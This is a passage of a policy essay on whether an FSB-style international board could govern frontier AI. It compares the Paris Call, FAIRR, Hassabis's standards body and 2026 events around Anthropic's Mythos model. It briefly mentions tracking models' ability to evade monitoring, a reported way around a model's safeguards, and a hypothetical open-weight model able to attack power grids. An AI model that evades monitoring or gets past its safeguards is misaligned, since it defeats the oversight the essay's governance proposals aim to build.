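Kaplan would track three things besides loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems more promising than any single figure. But OpenAI and Anthropic published their data voluntarily, despite the competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing gives rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Bank supervisors do not depend on voluntary disclosure because they can demand the figures.

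### Which regulators would the board coordinate?

It is unclear how many countries had an authority with comparable powers over frontier AI in late 2026, and the answer depends on what counts as one. The European Union comes closest. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers, with enforcement from August 2026. China's internet regulator requires companies to register public generative AI services and assess their security. In the United States, California has its own law, and in June the federal government restricted Anthropic's models through export controls, which were designed for trade and national security rather than routine supervision. Many other countries still lack rules for deploying advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog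 chair warns G20*.

Several governments also have AI safety or security institutes with technical skill. But most of these institutes test models with the developer's agreement and cannot block a release. Bringing them together would improve the testing without giving anyone the power to act on the results.

A board could help create the missing powers. After 2008, FSB standards led many countries to write new laws for winding down failed banks. But those countries already had supervisors with staff, budgets and access to the banks' books, and the FSB gave them new tools. An AI board founded now would first have to persuade most of its members to set up a regulator.

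### Would it sit "above" geopolitics?

Finance offers some support for Eurasia Group's claim that technoprudential governance would sit "above" geopolitics, because it shows that rival powers can work together in a technical body for years. The United States and China each hold three seats in the FSB, the most any country has. Both have let other members grade their bank rules, and their largest banks are on the same G-SIB list.

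The United States and China cooperate on financial stability because each benefits when the other's banks are sound. If a large bank in either country collapsed, creditors in the other would lose money. Capable AI is different because each government wants the stronger model for itself. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with the stated aim of limiting their military use there. A common limit on capability would also tend to preserve the existing ranking, which suits the leader more than the follower. The rivalry affects allies too, as it did Canada in June 2026.

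Finance is also less insulated from politics than Eurasia Group suggests. In his first letter as chair, in July 2025, Bailey appealed for continued cooperation amid geopolitical tension and growing fragmentation, according to the FSB. The United States and China have a stronger shared interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, since both would suffer. A board that began with that problem could borrow much more of the FSB's logic than one that tried to slow the race between the two countries.

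Finance is even further from meeting Bremmer and Suleyman's demand for rules with no gaps. Roughly half the world's countries have no link to the FSB, even through its regional groups. The FSB's standards are also voluntary, and an interim FSB review in October 2025 found that countries had still not fully, promptly or consistently implemented the G20's reforms, which left the financial system vulnerable to shocks.

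Financial regulation can work despite these gaps because large banks need access to a few big markets, whose regulators can set conditions. AI is partly similar, because so few companies train frontier models that a board with a handful of the right members could cover almost all of them. But the board could not cover what people do with an open-weight model after its release, however many members it had. The demand for complete coverage is therefore a reasonable goal for training but unrealistic for what happens afterward.

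### Other designs

Some governments are still interested in a new institution. In September 2026, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre led a call in Rovaniemi, Finland, for stronger controls on frontier AI. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed it. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

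That is a clear change from 2024, when the UN AI Advisory Body found little interest among states in an expensive new organisation. But exploring an institution is a modest commitment. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an institution made up mainly of European governments would have little direct authority over them.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) has proposed a body much closer to the FSB. SCSP is an American think tank that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to work on technological competition with China. Its paper *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a forum under the G20 that would agree on soft law, leave national regulators to implement it, and use peer review to press countries to comply. SCSP expects countries that fall short to lose business and investment, as happens to countries on the watch list of the Financial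 Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering.

The plan for FAIRR covers several details that Bremmer and Suleyman left open. FAIRR's members would be the G20, any other state that hosts an AI company above a certain compute threshold, and the companies themselves. States would together have twice as many votes as companies. Each state would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts. National governments would pay most of the costs.

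The voting rule favours the countries that lead in AI more than it first appears to. In a hypothetical forum of 20 states and 12 companies, where seven companies are American, four are Chinese and the companies have equal votes, the American government would hold about 16% of all votes and American companies another 19%, for a total of about 36% (the parts are rounded). China's government and companies would hold about 20%. A government could also raise its share by encouraging a large company to split its AI business in two. And if efficient developers can build strong models with less compute than outsiders assume, a compute threshold may leave out some of the most important companies.

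SCSP wants China in the forum partly to keep rules consistent and partly to stop China from gathering other states around rival rules. These are more realistic reasons than shared concern for a public good, and they show that SCSP treats the forum as part of the competition.

FAIRR's penalty is its weak point. Investors leave a country with badly regulated banks because they could lose their own money. They might not leave a country with lax AI rules if most of the harm fell on people elsewhere.

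Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger incentive in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Similarly, in aviation, a country can keep out airlines from places with poor safety oversight. The plan gives outsiders a reason to join without requiring them to obey an international regulator. However, customs officers would have to work out whether uncertified AI was used anywhere in a product's supply chain, which is much harder than checking where a plane comes from. If the United States or China stayed out, members would also have to choose between enforcing the ban and trading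 with one of the world's two largest economies.

Komaitis opposes creating any central body. He cites the internet, where separate organisations manage technical standards, addresses and domain names, and none runs the whole network. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network, and the response was uncoordinated. Security teams then formed in many countries and sectors, and in 1990 some of them set up a forum to exchange information. For AI, Komaitis wants many national and regional institutes that can test models, investigate incidents and compare results, so that a benchmark from Singapore can be used elsewhere and a flaw found in one country becomes known in the others.

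Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the early internet was. This matters because internet network operators could study attacks on their own systems, while an AI institute needs a company's permission, or a law, to examine a closed model properly. A network of such institutes is also better at spreading warnings than at stopping a release. But it can start before the major powers agree on anything, and it would train the national experts that a board like Bremmer and Suleyman's takes for granted.

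## Could the board give companies a formal role and act in a crisis?

Banks have no seat in the FSB, though officials consult and regulate them. Bremmer and Suleyman want AI companies to have a larger role, in which they would communicate directly with the proposed board and sign any agreement, subject to the states' final veto.

The direct line between companies and officials already fits how the FSB works. In May 2026 Anthropic was preparing to brief the FSB's members on security flaws that its model Mythos Preview had found in the financial system. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* reports that Bailey, the FSB's chair, had requested the briefing. An FSB spokesperson told Reuters that it welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms. But briefing officials doesn't make a company a party to their decisions, so having companies sign would depart from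 the FSB's model.

### What would a company's signature add?

Bremmer and Suleyman want to include companies partly because companies control the technology. They also argue that earlier technology companies had so much freedom that they overstepped, and regulators then reacted harshly. Involving companies from the start might prevent both the overreach and the backlash.

How much control a company has depends on which government is dealing with it. In June 2026 the United States got Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. Germany's central bank had no such power that spring and could only urge the European Union to demand access to Mythos. An agreement signed by companies might give a country without a leading AI developer cooperation that its government cannot order. This is a better argument for having companies sign than the general claim that states have lost control.

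The main objection to giving companies a formal role is regulatory capture. Companies have an advantage in any technical dispute because they know their own models best. Suleyman ran an AI company when he co-wrote the essay, and he has headed Microsoft's AI division since 2024. His stake in the industry is a good reason to look closely at the safeguards, though it doesn't refute the argument.

The essay's two safeguards are the states' veto and a warning that governments must guard against capture, but it gives no mechanism for doing so. The veto lets states block a rule they dislike, but companies can do more damage by weakening a strict rule during drafting, and a veto cannot restore what the companies removed. A government could also use its veto to protect a company based in its own country. These safeguards are too weak if companies help draft the rules. It would be safer to follow the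 FSB, where companies supply information and comment on proposals, but only officials write and approve them.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, AI executives and heads of government signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which gave companies something close to the role Bremmer and Suleyman wanted. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which would explain the added countries but not the missing company.

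The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories committed to issuing rapid alerts about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Other commitments are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, a promise with little effect in countries that have none. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in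 the meeting.

Two months earlier, Finland and Norway had led the Rovaniemi call, which asked for mandatory testing before deployment. The Paris text that they signed alongside companies is softer. This is only slight evidence that companies weaken the rules they help to write, because people tend to promise less than they demand of others. The leaders in Rovaniemi were mostly making demands of others, while the developers in Paris were making promises about themselves.

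### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman and now runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American regulator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. Brokers generally have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion can end a broker's business.

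Leading AI developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

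This plan has leverage that the Paris Call lacks, because few developers could do without the American market. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal within days of the plan's publication. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would oversee the new body, since it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations.

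By September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a private standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Without that oversight, a private body could test its members' models but could not stop anyone else from releasing a model. It is unclear whether the body had started work by early December.

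Nguyen and colleagues consider the FINRA model reasonable but identify five unresolved problems. One is independence. They compare industry funding to companies paying credit-rating agencies to rate their own bonds, which undermined public trust during the 2008 crisis. Public representatives hold a majority on FINRA's board, but they can also develop conflicts of interest. Access and talent are problems as well, because developers currently decide who may examine their models and employ many of the experts. Measurement is difficult because models become too capable for the benchmarks and a system can change after passing a test.

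Of the other two problems, legitimacy would be easier for an international board, because allies such as Japan and South Korea will be reluctant to take their standards from an American body that the industry funds. National security would be harder, because testing a model's hacking skills can reveal unknown software flaws that intelligence agencies would want. A board that included both the United States and China could not safely circulate a list of unpatched flaws to every member, as the FSB can with a paper on private credit.

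To protect independence, Nguyen and colleagues would separate defining "safe" and "tested" from running the tests. Only non-industry money would pay for the definitions, while companies could fund shared testing equipment. The proposed board could copy this arrangement, which would guard against capture better than a veto because it keeps company money away from drafting the definitions.

### Which companies would count, and what would they owe?

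Bremmer and Suleyman compare large technology firms to systemically important banks but give no criteria for choosing them. Hassabis would use benchmarks. A model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The thresholds would change as models improved, and the rules could cover open and closed models from any country.

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, whereas the Basel Committee's score measures how much damage a bank's failure would cause, so the two approaches can identify different companies. Suppose one company serves a closed model to 300 million people and thousands of businesses, while another has 50 employees and publishes an open-weight model that is just as good at hacking. A score like the Basel Committee's would identify the large company but miss the small one, whose collapse would hardly matter because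 its users already have copies of the model. Benchmarks would identify both, but wouldn't show how many hospitals would be in trouble if the large company's model went offline. A board would need to measure both how dangerous a model is and how much people depend on it.

Extra capital would be a poor obligation for either company. It would help a developer compensate victims, but some harm from AI can't be repaired. The amount would also be hard to set. Regulators already require banks to hold capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks, and according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), banks have sometimes objected because these risks are harder to measure than bad loans.

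A company that many others depend on could instead have to guarantee that its service continues. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack, and cites a Ukrainian programme from 2022 as an example. An AI developer could similarly have to keep an older model available or make it easy for customers to switch to a competitor.

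For developers of dangerous models, the obligations would be closer to the ones Hassabis lists: testing before release, strong internal security, vetting of key staff and enough money for safety research. He would at first only encourage most of these, and he expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry "significant prestige". Banks, by contrast, have reason to shrink their balance sheets to avoid a higher G-SIB bucket. If AI companies are eager to be designated, the obligations are probably too light.

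### What could the board do in a crisis?

Financial authorities have several tools for a crisis, but the FSB has none of them. Bremmer and Suleyman name only one such tool for AI, the takedown, so the last column of this table is an extrapolation.

| Tool in finance | Who holds it | Closest match for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency lending | Central banks | Spare computing power or a substitute model for customers who lose access |
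| Guarantees and deposit insurance | Governments and deposit insurers | Public compensation for victims |
| Winding up a failed bank | Resolution authorities, which are mostly national | Closing a failed developer's service and moving its customers elsewhere |
| Trading halts | Exchanges and market regulators | Suspending access to a model |

Lending and guarantees work partly because fear drives bank runs. If depositors believe the central bank will supply enough cash, they have less reason to withdraw their money, so a credible promise can end the panic. But a promise will not stop someone using a model to attack a power grid. The financial tools would therefore be more useful in an AI outage than in an AI attack.

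A board would have little time to act if, for example, someone anonymously posted a 500-gigabyte open-weight model that could break into the control systems of power grids.

- **09:00.** The model appears on a public hosting site. Anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download it in about 67 minutes, and a data centre with a ten-gigabit connection needs less than seven.
- **10:30.** Dozens of people have complete copies. No government has noticed.
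- **13:00.** A security researcher works out what the model can do and alerts a national AI security institute, which begins testing it.
- **18:00.** The institute confirms the danger. There are now 400 copies in 30 countries, some of them on file-sharing networks.
- **19:00.** The board holds an emergency call.
- **21:00.** The hosting site removes the model.

At 19:00, the board that Bremmer and Suleyman describe could order the site to remove the model, or direct the authorities in the site's home country to do so. An FSB-type body could only share the institute's findings and ask its members to act. If the site cooperates, the difference may be an hour or two. If it refuses, the power to order removal matters much more, but only if the government where the site operates will enforce the order.

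Neither body could recall the copies. Even if the authorities deleted 99% of them, four would remain, and the owner of any one could post the model again. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call wouldn't help, because it covers only operations within a developer's control.

The remaining work would be mostly defensive. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model, which would hinder attackers if the model needed more hardware than they owned. Breeden warns that attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs, so grid operators would have to fix the flaws quickly. An FSB-type network would be good at spreading this information and would not need the power to give orders.

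The board may have more time to act before such a model appears. Breeden says open models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. When a closed model shows a dangerous new skill, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download something similar. A board would probably achieve more by organising this preparation, and by requiring tests before developers release open weights, than by ordering takedowns afterwards.

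A closed model is much easier to stop because it runs only on computers that its developer controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the American order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. The company announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Customers could still use its older models. A developer would lose this control over a closed model if someone stole the model's weights and published them.

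### The response to Mythos

Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic, a private company, decided who would get the model first. It chose a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became available.

National authorities convened the first official meetings. On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of systemically important banks to the Treasury in Washington, Bloomberg reported. Canada's central bank discussed Mythos that week with the finance department and major banks, according to Narcity's *World must grapple with AI risks*.

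FSB representatives took up the subject about a week after the Washington meeting. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said the FSB would share the available information with its members. But Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports concern that little access to the model put financial systems outside the United States at a disadvantage. The FSB moved fast for an international body, but it could not give its members the means to test their own defences.

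Anthropic and the White House had the most influence over access to Mythos. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, bringing the total to roughly 120 organisations. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that European Commission officials were still preparing to ask for access in late May. A direct line from the board to Anthropic would have changed little here unless it gave members' experts the right to test the model.

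### The June export order

The American government acted alone on 12 June, when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence even for Anthropic's foreign employees. The company cut off American users too because it could not separate them from foreign users at short notice.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from a US company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

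The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, as Mayer Brown notes. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law.

The department exempted selected partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month at the government's request (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

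For 18 days, one government used much the same emergency power that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted for an international board, though against closed models. Customers abroad lost access, and their own governments had no formal say. A board could have asked testing institutes in several countries to examine the alleged flaw and published a joint finding. That might have pressured the US government, but a board without authority over its members could not have overruled the order.

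Even a joint finding would require an agreed way to judge how serious a flaw is. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic plans to develop a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If a board used this scale to decide when to take emergency action, companies would have written the criteria for action against themselves.
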